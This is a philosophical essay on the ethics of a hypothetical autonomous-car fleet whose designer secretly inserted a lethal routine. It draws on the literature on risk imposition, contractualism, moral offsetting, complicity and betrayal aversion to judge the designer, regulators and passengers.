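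The word "risk" is part of the trouble. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, lists several technical meanings, including the probability of an unwanted event and its statistical expectation value. Neither depends on who imposes the risk, or why. In later work, Hansson proposes that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Ordinary traffic may qualify, since most people both impose its risks and benefit from it. The harmful routine doesn't qualify, because it benefits nobody on the road.

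Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that an absolute ban on killing innocent people can treat uncertainty in only three ways, all of them bad. If the ban applies whenever there is any chance of a death, it forbids driving. If it applies only when a death is certain, it almost never applies. If it applies above some threshold probability, it may permit each of two independent acts but forbid anyone to do both.

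The threshold version gives strange results for System B. Suppose the limit is a 1 in a million chance of killing someone. The code adds one hundredth of that risk to a single trip, but the fleet makes 10 billion such trips a year, so the code is virtually certain to kill somebody. If each trip counts as a separate act, no act exceeds the limit, but if releasing the software counts as one act, it easily does. The result therefore depends on how the designer divides up the driving, which seems wrong.

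Huemer also considers a limit on the risk to any one person. In his example, a soldier can end a war in either of two ways. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 percent chance of being an innocent non-combatant, or have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. A limit of 10 percent per person forbids the shooting and allows the bomb, which is absurd. The inserted code also picks its victims at random. If the fleet serves about 10 million people, the code gives each of them a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying in a year, and a limit per person could easily allow that even though about 100 of them will die. (Huemer argues that double effect doesn't solve the problem either, since people can be unsure whether someone they intend to harm is innocent.)

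### A right that benefits can outweigh

Huemer proposes giving the reason against killing a finite weight and multiplying it by the probability of causing death. McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, reaches a similar position in terms of rights. McCarthy thinks everyone has a right against every risk of harm, but that a large enough benefit can outweigh it. If I need a little of your medicine to save my life while you are on holiday, I may take it, but I will owe you compensation. Likewise, a small benefit is enough to justify a tiny risk, but a serious risk requires a very large benefit.

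This explains why people may drive, but McCarthy raises a difficulty. Most people would allow a Sunday drive, taken purely for pleasure, that imposes a 1 in a million risk of death on a man who lives near the road. They would not allow someone to get the same pleasure from firing a revolver with a million chambers at him, even though the risk and the benefit are identical. McCarthy suggests that the shooter's intention makes the difference.

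Smith doubts this. Suppose my toaster is broken, and somebody offers me toast if I play low-risk Russian roulette on a stranger. I want only breakfast and have no wish to endanger the stranger, but accepting would be hardly better than playing for the thrill. Robert Nozick suggested instead that activities such as driving and mining have value for society and are a normal part of people's lives. Smith replies that a society could make low-risk roulette a tradition without making it much more acceptable.

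Smith's own approach distinguishes risk based on probability from risk based on what is normal. This seems promising for System B, because a car that runs the routine isn't malfunctioning, however rarely it does so.

We can judge the routine before philosophers settle this question, because it is an easier case than the roulette. It produces no benefit, except perhaps the designer's satisfaction, to weigh against anybody's right. The passenger's trip, by contrast, has a purpose, and a human driver would have been more dangerous, so on McCarthy's account the passenger probably needs little more justification than wanting to get somewhere.

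### Complaints before and after the fact

Contractualists hope to avoid both paralysis and relying on totals by asking what people could justify to one another. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only because of how it affects them individually, so many small complaints never add up to a large one. Contractualists instead compare principles by the strongest complaint that any one person would have against each.

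In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen (2019) describes a dispute about when people make these complaints. On the ex post view, they complain about what actually happens to them, while on the ex ante view they complain about their prospects beforehand, so a death counts for less the more unlikely it is. Scanlon originally held the ex post view but later changed his mind, crediting the philosopher Johann Frick.

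In Frick's main example, a virus will kill a million children. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of full recovery and a 0.1 percent chance of death, so about 1,000 will die. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) assigns illustrative values of 10 to full health, 8 to life with the paralysed leg and 0 to death. The risky vaccine is then worth 9.99 to each child beforehand, compared with 8 for the safe one, so the ex ante view favours the risky vaccine. The ex post view favours the safe vaccine, because a child who dies has a stronger complaint than any child with a paralysed leg.

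The table applies both views to the cars, assuming that the 10 million people all have average exposure to traffic.

| Choice | Ex ante: each person's yearly risk of death | Ex post: people who die but would have lived otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| System B over human driving | Falls from 12 to 2 in 100,000 | About 200 |
| Human driving over System B | Rises from 2 to 12 in 100,000 | About 1,200 |
| System B over System C | Rises from 1 to 2 in 100,000 | About 100, all killed by the code |
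| System C over System B | Falls from 2 to 1 in 100,000 | Nobody |

Judged by the risk each person faces beforehand, everyone in the table is better off with System B than with human drivers, but worse off than with System C. The loss from keeping System B is small, but nobody would have a complaint against using System C instead, so the loss is enough to rule out the routine.

Exposure varies from person to person, however. System B is six times safer per mile, so a person whose quiet street gets more than six times as much traffic once the cars arrive will be in more danger than before. Conventional risk analysis would allow other people's gains to offset this added danger. The stricter standard for clinical trials requires the benefits to each participant to outweigh that participant's own risks.

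Ex post, contractualists have difficulty choosing between System B and human driving, because the strongest complaint on each side is that somebody died who could have lived, and they can't simply count the complaints. Scanlon tried to break such ties by letting each member of the larger group object that their presence would otherwise make no difference, an argument philosophers still dispute. There is no tie between System B and System C, because about 100 people can object to System B and nobody can object to System C.

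System D would be wrong for the same reason under both views, so neither explains why inserted harm might be worse than a neglected bug. The views lead to different conclusions when the code does some good. Suppose it saved each person ten hours of travel a year and still killed 100 people. Many people would accept an extra 1 in 100,000 risk of death for that, so the ex ante view could permit it. The ex post view would not, because no single person's ten hours can outweigh a death. Critics point out that reasoning this strict would also rule out aviation and bridge building.

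### When the victim already exists but nobody knows who it is

The ex ante view has the opposite problem of permitting too much. Before anyone is chosen, nearly everyone might stand to gain from a rule that subjects a few randomly selected people to lethal medical experiments. Frick responds with a decomposition test, under which a procedure is acceptable only if each step can be justified to everyone at the time it is taken. The rule fails this test because nobody could justify the experiment to the people selected for it.

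Rüger raises a different worry. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, 25 of them made of extra-heavy glass, and you must choose where he shoots. If he shoots at the weak box, the person inside dies. If he shoots at the other 25, the debris disfigures everyone in them, reducing their well-being from 10 to 9.5. When you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists will tell you to spare her. But if the boxes are opaque, letting the villain shoot at the weak box gives each hostage an expected well-being of about 9.6, against 9.5 for the alternative, so the ex ante view favours letting him kill whoever is in it. Rüger can't see why making the boxes opaque should justify letting the villain kill Zeta.

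The inserted code could work like the opaque boxes. Suppose it contains a fixed schedule of victims, and the designer has died without telling anyone who is on it. As far as anybody knows, each member of the public has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being next year's victim, but certain people are already doomed. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints only by objective risk, not by ignorance, which would give the people on the schedule a much stronger complaint than people who face a genuinely random routine. The proposal is attractive here, but it depends on the existence of objective chances, which Rüger doubts.

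Suikkanen's solution is to keep the ex post view but let people complain about risks as well as harms. Someone who survives Russian roulette can complain about the risk, and someone who dies can complain about both the risk and the death. On this account, Ana, the cyclist whom the routine kills, has the strongest complaint, but the millions of people who got home safely have a small one too. It is hard to say how small, because Suikkanen leaves open how much weight a risk should have.

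### Saving some people and killing others

Ana would almost certainly have been safe with human drivers. Patrick Lin's 2013 essay, *The Ethics of Saving Lives With Autonomous Cars Are Far Murkier Than You Think*, discusses victims like her. At the time, road accidents killed about 32,000 Americans a year. Lin observed that if self-driving cars halved that figure, they might save 20,000 people but cause 4,000 new deaths. The families of those 4,000 would find little comfort in the net gain of 16,000 lives.

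When Bryant Walker Smith of Stanford put a similar dilemma to audiences, they were largely unconcerned as long as the cars saved more people than they killed. Lin thought the number of new deaths relative to lives saved might matter. If the cars saved all 32,000 people who would otherwise have died but killed 31,000 others, the public would be slower to accept them, even though 1,000 fewer people would die. Requiring the cars to save two or three times as many people as they kill would be hard to defend, because any such ratio is arbitrary.

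Lin nevertheless offered a defence of the exchange. Most of the old victims were unlucky, and there was no particular reason for them to be the ones who died, so replacing them with other unlucky people need not wrong anybody. The new victims have a right not to be killed, but if that means a right not to be an accident victim, Lin wrote, "no one has that right to begin with."

This works fairly well for System A. Since nobody knows how to prevent the deaths it causes, the company can tell the victims' families that it did what it could. But Lin's claim is too broad. Beth's drunk driving could end in what most people would call an accident, yet Adam surely has a right that she not drive drunk. Nobody has a right against accidents that happen despite other people's reasonable care. The victims of System D's bug can complain that the designer did not take that care.

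The defence doesn't apply to the deaths from System B's routine, because they are not accidents. The routine also saves nobody, so it doesn't exchange one set of unlucky people for another.

Even the families of System A's victims may have a claim to compensation. Endörfer, in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, argues that the ex ante view can't explain why victims of useful but risky activities should be compensated. If the risk was acceptable to each of them beforehand, it is hard to see what complaint remains once they are harmed. Compensation might complete the justification for System A, where the deaths come with the benefits, but it couldn't do so for the inserted routine, where money set aside for the families would only put a price on killings the company had planned.

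### What secrecy adds

Suppose the company's app truthfully tells passengers that the cars kill 2 people per billion miles, and the passengers tap a button to accept. They know the total risk, but they have probably not agreed to the harmful code. A skydiver who accepts a 1 in 100,000 chance that the parachute will fail has not given the person who packs it permission to sabotage every 200,000th parachute, even if the 1 in 100,000 figure already includes the sabotage.

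Passengers agree to the risk that is left after an honest effort at safety. As a defender of aggregate statistics might point out, their consent counts even though they can't say how much of the risk comes from fog and how much from worn tyres. But they can reasonably assume that the company has tried to reduce both, and a concealed routine makes that assumption false. So does a concealed bug that the designer could have fixed without giving anything up, which means the same objection applies to System D.

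Secrecy also makes it harder for people to avoid the cars or demand System C, and it gives passengers a complaint even if they arrive safely. Suikkanen lists being unable to rely on the assurances of others among the things people can object to on Scanlon's theory. Experiments have found that people particularly dislike betrayal by products meant to protect them, but the passengers' complaint does not depend on their feeling that dislike.

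Publishing the code would remove the deception. Lin asked in 2013 whether passengers should have to give informed consent before riding in something that "may purposely cause our own deaths". His example was a car that drives into a ditch to avoid a school bus, where the passenger might die for other people's benefit. An adult who read about System B's routine and still chose to ride could hardly claim to have been misled.

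They could still complain that the designer withheld System C. Even if someone agrees to the better of two bad options, the person who withheld a third may not have treated them well.

Disclosure does much less for pedestrians. Lin also asked whether cars should signal their crash settings to people nearby. A sign on the roof might warn Ana about the routine, but nobody would have asked for her permission, and she could refuse only by staying off the streets. She never agreed to human drivers either. The risk from careful drivers is acceptable for some other reason, such as the value of transport to people including her. The routine has no such justification, so most of the wrong would remain even if she were told about it.

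### Asking a machine to do it

The designer might say that the car does the killing, not a person. The natural response is that people may program a machine to do something only if they would be allowed to do it themselves. Francis and Karhu (2023), in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, call this the Reduction to Acts Thesis and argue that it is false, because a programmer is sometimes allowed to do what someone acting on the spot is not.

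Programming a machine in advance to kill might be permissible even when ordering the same killing on the spot would be wrong. One reason is that other people can respond to a program they know about. Police robots might have orders to answer any hostage-taking with lethal force, even though the hostages would die. If would-be kidnappers knew this, they might never take any hostages, and so programming the robots that way might be permissible. It would still be wrong for an officer to order such an attack once a kidnapper had taken someone.

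Another reason is that programmers often don't know who will benefit. Francis and Karhu imagine three unconscious patients, Ali, Bianca and Annabelle, with a disease that will kill two of them. Each is equally likely to be spared. A drug reverses the result, killing the one who would have lived and curing the others. If a doctor already knows that Ali would live, giving the drug means killing Ali to save Bianca and Annabelle, and most people would object. But if someone must program a robot before anybody knows who would live, the drug cuts each patient's chance of dying from two thirds to one third.

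To show that programming the robot is permissible, Francis and Karhu divide the drug into three, each affecting one patient. Giving Ali his own drug is like performing a dangerous operation that halves his risk of death, which seems clearly right. The same is true for Bianca and Annabelle. Giving all three drugs has the same effect as giving the single drug, so giving the single drug should be permissible too.

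A critic can reply that the programmer already knows what they would think once the facts came in. Whichever patient turned out to be healthy, it would seem wrong to kill that patient, so it should seem wrong now. Francis and Karhu answer with an example about aspirin. Most people would save one life rather than cure any number of headaches, yet few think we should stop delivering painkillers, even though the extra traffic will almost certainly kill somebody. This is a good reply, but it also suggests that ordinary moral judgements about known and unknown victims may not be fully consistent.

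Frick would apply the decomposition test to machines as well as people, since a machine can stand in for a human agent. Francis and Karhu think this is a mistake. When a machine kills someone, they argue, the only things anyone has to justify are human acts, such as programming and deploying it. In System B's case, perhaps no one is acting when Ana dies, but the designer still has to justify writing and releasing the code.

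Neither argument against the Reduction to Acts Thesis helps justify System B. A secret routine can't deter anybody, and publishing it could meet the deterrence requirement only if that discouraged something worse than the killings. Not knowing who the victims will be makes a program easier to justify only when each person stands to gain from it, and this routine doubles everyone's risk compared with System C.

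### How much risk the killer took

Suppose the routine does kill Ana. The designer might say in defense that the chance of this was tiny, and that defense has some merit. Lazar (2017), in *Risky Killing*, argues that killing an innocent person is a more serious wrong when the killer thought the act was more likely to kill someone innocent. In his main example, a demolition worker blows up a building and kills a man trapped inside. This is worse if the worker had heard what was probably a human voice, and the chance that someone was inside was 80 percent, than if checks had reduced that chance to 1 percent.

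Lazar thinks that killing someone is worse when the act was more likely to kill them, even when the killing is intentional. On this view, shooting someone dead with a 1,000-chamber revolver is worse if it held 999 bullets than if it held one. The designer could compare the harmful routine to a revolver with 100 million chambers.

But Lazar thinks the relevant risk is the probability of killing some innocent person, not the probability of killing the particular person who dies. The worker would wrong the victim no less if ten people had been equally likely to be the one inside the building. The code has a 1 in 100 million chance of killing someone on any one trip, but the designer released it into a fleet that makes 10 billion trips a year. The designer was therefore practically certain that it would kill somebody, and the small risk to Ana personally does not mitigate the wrong.

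By that measure, System A's company was also practically certain to kill somebody, as is anyone who launches a large fleet. Lazar's argument from respect helps to distinguish these cases. An act shows roughly how much the agent values other people's lives relative to what the agent hoped to gain. If the demolition worker accepts an 80 percent chance of a death, she can't value avoiding it at more than 1.25 times the profit from the job. System A's company accepts about 200 deaths to prevent about 1,200, which is compatible with valuing lives very highly. System D's designer accepts 100 deaths a year to avoid a fix that costs nothing, and so gives those lives no weight. A malicious designer of System B counts the deaths as a gain.

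Lazar also argues that people have an interest in security, meaning that their safety should not depend on luck when others are willing to harm them. System B makes Ana safer than human drivers would, but it may make her less secure, because somebody has decided that she may die if the routine happens to pick her. Human traffic also leaves her survival partly to luck, though, because it includes drunk and reckless drivers.

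Even if the passenger in the car that kills Ana knew about the routine, they took a far smaller risk with other people's lives than the designer did.

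## What to do if the harmful code cannot be removed

Many objections to System B depend on engineers being able to produce System C, the same car without the lethal routine. But the routine could be so entangled with the steering software that engineers would need six months to rewrite it, or might never manage to. In the meantime, whoever controls the fleet has to choose between leaving System B on the road and sending its passengers back to human drivers.

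If the harmful routine cannot be removed, nobody can prevent the deaths it causes without accepting a larger number of other deaths. This doesn't excuse the designer, who could have left the routine out, but a regulator who inherits the problem cannot choose System B without it. The objection that the routine imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it is also weaker, because most people are in less danger with System B than with human drivers. Anyone who still wants to withdraw System B must either doubt that it will go on killing only 200 people a year, or think that saving 1,000 lives a year does not justify letting deliberate killings continue.

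### The cost of a month without the fleet

At 100 billion miles a year, the fleet drives about 8.3 billion miles a month. System B kills about 17 people over that distance and human drivers would kill about 100, so withdrawing the cars for a month would result in about 83 more deaths. Templeton (2019), in *Trolleys, Risk and Consequences*, estimates the harm from delaying safer cars in the same way, by multiplying the extra miles people will drive by the difference in risk.

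The main reason to pay that price is the fear that the designer hid something worse. Suppose there may be another routine, which nobody has found, that would kill 10,000 people if it ran. If the chance of its running this month is *p*, withdrawing the cars prevents 10,000 × *p* expected deaths, which is more than 83 once *p* exceeds about 0.8 percent. In general, withdrawal reduces expected deaths when

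chance that the hidden routine runs that month × deaths if it runs > extra deaths from going back to human drivers

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Extra deaths from a month's withdrawal | Withdrawal saves lives if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|
| Basic case: the hidden routine would kill 10,000 people | 83 | 0.83% |
| It would kill 1,000 | 83 | 8.3% |
| It would kill 100,000 | 83 | 0.083% |
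| Human drivers kill 9.9 people per billion miles instead of 12 | 66 | 0.66% |
| People replace only half the miles with driving, and nobody dies on the other half | 33 | 0.33% |

Whether to withdraw the cars depends mainly on the hidden routine, because estimates of its death toll and its probability could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. The death rate for human drivers matters much less, since nobody disputes it by more than about a fifth. How people would travel without the cars matters more than that rate. If they drove only a sixth of the miles themselves and travelled the rest by some perfectly safe means, withdrawing the cars would cause no extra deaths, even if there were no hidden routine.

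The size of the fleet may not affect the decision. If a hidden routine would kill in proportion to the number of cars on the road, a fleet a tenth as large would have a tenth of the benefit and a tenth of the danger, so the threshold would still be 0.8 percent. Withdrawing half the cars would likewise halve both the benefit and the danger, so on these numbers either withdrawing every car or withdrawing none will always be at least as good.

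An investigator who thinks there is a 20 percent chance that another routine exists, and a 10 percent chance that it would run within a year if it did, should put the chance for an average month at about 0.17 percent, a fifth of the threshold. But the risk is higher in the month after the discovery, because a designer who can still send instructions to the cars might set off the second routine on learning that somebody has found the first. Cutting off the designer's access would be much cheaper than withdrawing the fleet, but it wouldn't stop a routine that runs on a timer.

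If engineers can never produce System C, the same calculation applies to years instead of months, and the threshold is 10 percent a year. A fleet that was certain to kill an extra 10,000 people at some point in the next ten years would kill 12,000 over the decade, as many as human drivers would. Someone who thinks deaths in one huge disaster are worse than the same number of scattered deaths would prefer the human drivers.

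Withdrawal could also have effects after it ends. Suppose the cars return as System C after a month, but a tenth of the passengers are so alarmed that they keep using human drivers for another year. Those 10 billion miles would result in about 110 additional deaths, more than the withdrawal itself. But passengers might be more alarmed to learn that a regulator had left cars with a known lethal routine on the road. It is hard to say in advance which would damage public trust more.

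### Calabresi's deity and Harris's lottery

If the suspicion is too weak to justify withdrawal, the remaining objection is that nobody should accept benefits that come with deliberate killings. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi gave his students a similar choice, which he describes in a 1985 book quoted in Futility Closet's *The Evil Deity* (2010). An evil deity offers any gift people want, idealistic or greedy, as long as it doesn't save lives. In return, the deity will pick 1,000 young people at random every year and kill them horribly. Almost all the students refuse. Calabresi then asks how the gift differs from the car, which was killing about 55,000 people a year.

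One difference is that the deity wants people to die, whereas most road deaths are accidents. The deity also demands the deaths in exchange for the gift but could provide it without them, just as System B's designer could have provided safe cars without the routine. In these respects, System A is like the ordinary car and System B is like the deity's offer.

But the students' refusal is weak evidence against System B, because Calabresi's condition means that nobody dies as a result of refusing. Keating, in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, gives a good reason to turn down such a gift. Death and serious injury ruin people's ability to pursue almost any aim, while few benefits improve it to the same extent, so only some gains justify a significant risk of devastating injury, and most conveniences do not. With System B, however, the gain is fewer deaths and injuries,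 so Keating's priority for avoiding harm counts both for and against using it.

To match System B, the deity would have to offer to prevent 1,100 deaths a year in return for killing 100 people. Calabresi says he will later drop the condition about saving lives, which would allow such an offer. Some people would still refuse it, but they could hardly find the offer itself shocking.

In the other well-known case, the deaths do produce the benefit. In *The Survival Lottery* (1975), Harris imagines two patients, Y, who needs a heart, and Z, who needs lungs. The patients propose that everyone should have a lottery number. Whenever doctors could save two or more dying patients with transplants but had no organs for them, a computer would pick a healthy person at random, and the doctors would kill that person and use the organs. Everyone's chance of living to old age might rise. Harris suggests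 that the risk of being picked might be lower than the risk of dying on the roads, which most people don't worry much about.

A simple way to compare the cases is to imagine that the killing stops and nothing else changes.

| Case | Why people die | What happens if the killing stops |
|---|---|---|
| Calabresi's deity | The deity demands it | People keep the gift, unless the deity takes it back |
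| Harris's lottery | Patients need their organs | The patients die |
| System B's routine | The designer wanted crashes | The cars save 100 more people a year |

The lottery's organisers can say that they kill people to save others, but System B's designer has no such defence because the routine saves nobody. A regulator who keeps System B on the road has a better defence than the organisers, because the regulator doesn't need the deaths and would be glad if the routine never ran again. Harris's patients similarly claim that the donor's death is no part of their plan, since they want only the organs and would be just as happy with artificial ones. But without artificial organs, they need to cut up a healthy person, while the regulator doesn't need anything from the people the routine kills.

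Defenders of the lottery can also answer the charge that it is unfair to die because a computer picked one's number. In *Utility and the Survival Lottery*, published in *Philosophy* two years after Harris's paper, Peter Singer replied that it is equally unfair to die because one has caught a kidney disease. He argued that the procedure is not itself unfair if inflicting one arbitrary death is the only way to prevent four. Inserting the routine fails that condition because it was never the only way to prevent any deaths. Keeping the fleet running may meet it for as long as System C is unavailable.

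### Whether lives saved can make up for a killing

The designer might point to the whole record, in which the driving software saves eleven people for every one the routine kills. This appeals to moral offsetting, the idea that doing good can make up for doing harm. A familiar example is a traveller who pays to have as much carbon removed from the air as their flight emitted.

The blogger Scott Alexander applied the idea of offsetting harm to murder in Slate Star Codex's *Ethics Offsets*. By one estimate at the time, $3,340 given to global health charities saved a life. Alexander imagined a millionaire who gives a hundred times as much, to be sure of saving somebody, and then kills a man he dislikes. The millionaire can also compensate for the side effects by donating to the police and funding tax cuts for the frightened neighbours, and he can save ten people from the victim's town. The best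 objection Alexander could find was that the murder crosses a line that less scrupulous people might then cross too.

Some of the blog's readers had a better argument. Only the millionaire's decision connects the donation to the murder, and he could give the money and kill nobody. One reader compared the people he would save to hostages, with the murder as the ransom. Another recalled the philosopher G. A. Cohen's example of a kidnapper. Parents may have good reason to pay for their child's return, but the kidnapper can't argue that they should pay because children belong with their parents, since the kidnapper is the one keeping them apart. Similarly, a regulator can argue that System B should stay on the road because there is no other way to save 1,000 people a year, but the designer who entangled the routine with the steering software can't make that argument.

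Alexander's *Axiology, Morality, Law* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) distinguishes axiology, which concerns which states of the world are better, from morality, the rules that let people trust one another. It concludes that "you can offset axiology, but not morality." Someone whose power plant emits a million tons of carbon can make up for it by preventing 1.1 million tons elsewhere, but someone who spits in a stranger's face can't make up for it by paying to prevent other spitting, although spitting does far less damage. Inserting the harmful code breaks a moral rule in this sense, so the lives the software saves don't offset it. Alexander allows an exception when the benefit obviously outweighs any possible harm, such as curing all cancer forever, but advises caution about anything less, which includes saving eleven lives for each one lost.

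Alexander was responding to the philosopher Amanda Askell, whose *Can we offset immorality?* (2016) describes some offsetting as a forced trade, in which one individual suffers so that others can be better off. This may be acceptable to someone who counts only harm, but probably not on most theories of justice. Askell gave three reasons why even people who count only harm should refuse to offset serious wrongs. There is usually a better option, the practice would undermine useful social norms, and people who behave this way tend to do more harm in the long run. But Askell found it worrying that all three reasons depend on how the world happens to be. The first reason applies to System B's designer, who had the better option of writing the same software without the routine.

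### Offsetting a risk

A defender could reply that the designer raised one risk while lowering a larger one, and didn't murder anyone in particular. In *Offsetting and Risk Imposition*, Barry and Cullity (2021) ask when a person may do something risky because they also reduce risk. In their main example, a boat trip releases enough toxin into a river to cause, on average, one cancer death in a town downstream. If the boater also runs a machine that removes the same amount of toxin, the townspeople are in no more danger than if the boater had stayed at home. Barry and Cullity think this trip is permissible.

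They think the boating trip would be wrong in two variations, which Berkey (2024) discusses in detail in *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?* In one, the townspeople have already paid the boater to remove the toxin, so they are entitled to the cleaner water and the boater can't pollute it again on a pleasure trip. In the other, the boater removes nothing but pays a neighbour, Ned, to cancel an equally polluting trip, and then goes boating instead.

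Both variations resemble System B. A company that sells rides as safe already owes its customers careful driving, so it can't use that driving to justify a separate danger. The fleet also saves lives mainly by taking human drivers off the road, much as the boater keeps Ned off the river. If saving those lives doesn't count in the company's favor, the accidental deaths need a separate justification, which the value of transport may provide. The harmful routine has no such justification. The comparison with Ned is imperfect, however, because his trip would have been wrong and most human driving isn't.

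Berkey thinks it is too strict to give no credit for stopping other people's risky acts. Suppose the river already contains 1,000 units of toxin, and the boater and Ned are each about to add 100 more. The boater could spend $100 to remove 100 units, leaving 1,100 in the river. Or the boater could pay Ned $50 to stay at home and spend another $50 to remove 50 units, leaving 1,050. Barry and Cullity's test allows the first plan and forbids the second, even though the second is safer for the town. Berkey would require the boater to spend at least as much as removing all the toxin would cost, in whatever way reduces the danger most. This rule would let System B's company count some of the human crashes it prevents, but it still doesn't help the designer, who could have eliminated the routine's risk at no cost.

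Barry and Cullity make a similar point in a later paper, *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?* They say that people who can do something either with or without a serious risk to others can't justify the risky way by saying they spent the savings on doing more good elsewhere.

Hill, in *No Special Morality for Carbon Emitting*, doubts that even the original boat trip is permissible. Hill describes a gun with a switch that dissolves bullets other people have already fired. Someone shoots recklessly into a crowd to see how the gun works, leaving the switch on just long enough to save as many people as the shots kill. The same number of people die as if the shooter had stayed at home, but the shooting is plainly wrong, because the shooter could have turned on the switch without firing. Hill thinks the boater should likewise have run the machine and found some other way to have fun.

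The clearest explanation of why the driving software doesn't justify the routine seems to be that the designer could have had one without the other, just as someone could flip the switch without shooting anyone. The case would be much harder if each shot were needed to save eleven people. A regulator who can't remove the routine from the cars is in roughly that position, but the designer was in it only by choice.

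Byrne (2022), in *Increasing the risk that someone will die*, offers a different explanation, which still works when the two acts can't be separated. Byrne distinguishes raising the risk that someone will die from raising the risk that you will kill them. In one case, a gunman is about to play Russian roulette with Ben, using four bullets and a revolver with eight chambers. Annie swaps the revolver for one with six chambers, which raises the risk to Ben, and then steals a bullet, which brings the risk back down to one half. Ben dies, but Byrne thinks Annie hasn't wronged him. In another case, Annie fires a bullet into the air and stops somebody else from doing the same. Her bullet comes down and kills Ben. She has wronged him because she killed him, and she would have wronged him even if she had prevented four other shots.

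Byrne guesses that risk is like money in a bank account. Once deposits and withdrawals have mixed, nobody can say which part of the balance came from whom. A killing is different because it has a particular killer and a particular victim. The designer resembles another of Byrne's characters, who slips a live round in among a gunman's blanks. If that round kills Ben, she has killed him, no matter how many blanks there were. On this view, the designer killed Ana, the cyclist hit by a System B car, even though the software saved 1,100 people.

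### Who becomes complicit by keeping the cars

Passengers or regulators who keep using System B after the discovery may seem to be taking part in what the routine does, even though they did not write it.

The strongest objection to leaving the cars in use is that the regulator then authorizes the killings. Before the discovery, the routine killed about eight people a month and only the designer had approved it. Now it kills the same number with official permission. The regulator knows roughly how many people will die and could stop the killings tomorrow, but decides not to. If the designer wanted strangers to die, the regulator is helping to carry out the plan. It may also encourage other designers, much as paying ransoms encourages hostage-taking. Designers who expect regulators to tolerate lethal code that cannot be removed have a strong reason to entangle it as thoroughly as possible,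 which they would not have if they expected a ban.

It is reasonable to worry that keeping System B on the road would encourage other designers to hide harmful code. But keeping it there for six months saves about 500 people, so the precedent would have to cause more than 500 deaths elsewhere to justify withdrawing it. There can't be many designers who would hide lethal code in a car. The threat of prison probably deters them more than the threat of a recall, and the state can imprison the designer without withdrawing the cars.

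Withdrawing the cars would still involve the regulator in killing, which is a point in favour of renewing the permit. Harris's patients tell their doctors that refusing to save them amounts to killing them. The doctors could answer that they aren't responsible for a death they could prevent only by doing something forbidden, such as murdering a healthy person. A regulator that withdrew System B would need a similar answer for the families of the 83 extra people who died each month. It would have to show that leaving the cars on the road is also forbidden, and that is much harder to show for renewing a permit than for cutting out a healthy person's heart.

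Templeton asks whether putting robotaxis on the road is killing to save lives or taking risks to save lives, and thinks people object only to the first. But a friend of Templeton's thought it would be wrong to test self-driving cars if 100 people died in the tests, even if the cars then saved a million. Keeping System A on the road is clearly taking risks. Keeping System B there is harder to classify, because the regulator is risking that somebody else's killings will continue.

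Berkey helps distinguish good reasons for tolerating the routine from bad ones. People shouldn't use someone else's wrongdoing to justify things that benefit only themselves. But wrongdoing can sometimes permit others to do what would normally be wrong. For example, a bystander may injure an attacker to save the victim, and the victim's interests justify this, not the bystander's. Similarly, a regulator may leave System B running for the sake of the people whom human drivers would otherwise kill. The company can't use its revenue as a justification. If it keeps the cars running for the public's benefit, it could show this by spending the profits on rewriting the software.

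The regulator's defence also holds only while the regulator is trying to remove the routine. If it stopped pressing for System C because 200 deaths a year seemed good enough, it would be accepting 100 killings a year to save itself some work.

A passenger's part is much smaller. Someone who travels ten miles a day in a System B car has about a 1 in 270,000 chance each year of being aboard when the routine kills somebody. With a human driver, their annual chance of being in a car that accidentally kills somebody would be about 1 in 23,000. A passenger who switches to human drivers to avoid any part in a murder therefore makes it considerably more likely that their journeys will end in a death. On Byrne's account, a passenger who chooses System B may not be killing anyone, but only raising and lowering the risk that people will die, in which case the overall reduction in risk counts in their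 favour. Byrne admits that it can be hard to say who has killed whom, and it is hard to say for a passenger who knowingly summons a car containing the routine.

Paying a fare can make riding in System B harder to justify. If a rogue employee wrote the routine, fares fund an otherwise useful service. But if the company's owners ordered it, fares go to the people responsible for the killings, so a passenger has a good reason to stop paying, even though one lost fare won't save anybody. People who can easily take a train have little excuse for riding in System B, because a train avoids both the routine and human drivers.

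## How people judge harm from a device meant to protect them

Someone who would rather ride with a human driver than in a safer car containing the lethal routine accepts more danger to avoid one particular way of dying. People make similar choices about ordinary safety equipment. In 2003, Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff published experiments on what they called betrayal aversion, a strong dislike of being harmed by something one relies on for protection.

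### The airbag choice

*The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task* (Aimone, Ball and King-Casas, 2015) describes the best-known of these experiments, in which participants chose between two cars that differed only in their airbags. In a serious crash, drivers of the first car had a 2 percent chance of dying. Drivers of the second had a 1 percent chance of dying from the impact, plus a 0.01 percent chance that the force of the airbag would kill them when they would otherwise have survived. The second car's total risk was 1.01 percent, about half the first car's. More than two thirds of participants chose the first car.

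When Koehler and Gershoff offered a plain choice between a 2 percent risk and a 1.01 percent risk, people preferred the lower one, so they had not misread the numbers. Betrayal aversion also appeared with vaccines and smoke alarms. The Skeptical OB's *Vaccination and betrayal aversion* (2011) gives the smoke-alarm version, in which a tenant chooses between a flat with an older alarm and a 2 percent risk of dying in a fire, and one with a newer alarm and a 1.01 percent risk.

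In 10,000 serious crashes, 200 drivers of the first car would die, compared with 101 drivers of the second. Choosing the first car prevents 1 death from the airbag and adds 100 from the impact. For every billion miles driven, replacing System B with human drivers prevents 1 death from the routine and adds 11 accidental deaths. Most participants chose the first car, a much worse exchange, even though they would bear the risk themselves and nobody wished them harm. It would therefore not be surprising if many people refused to ride in System B.

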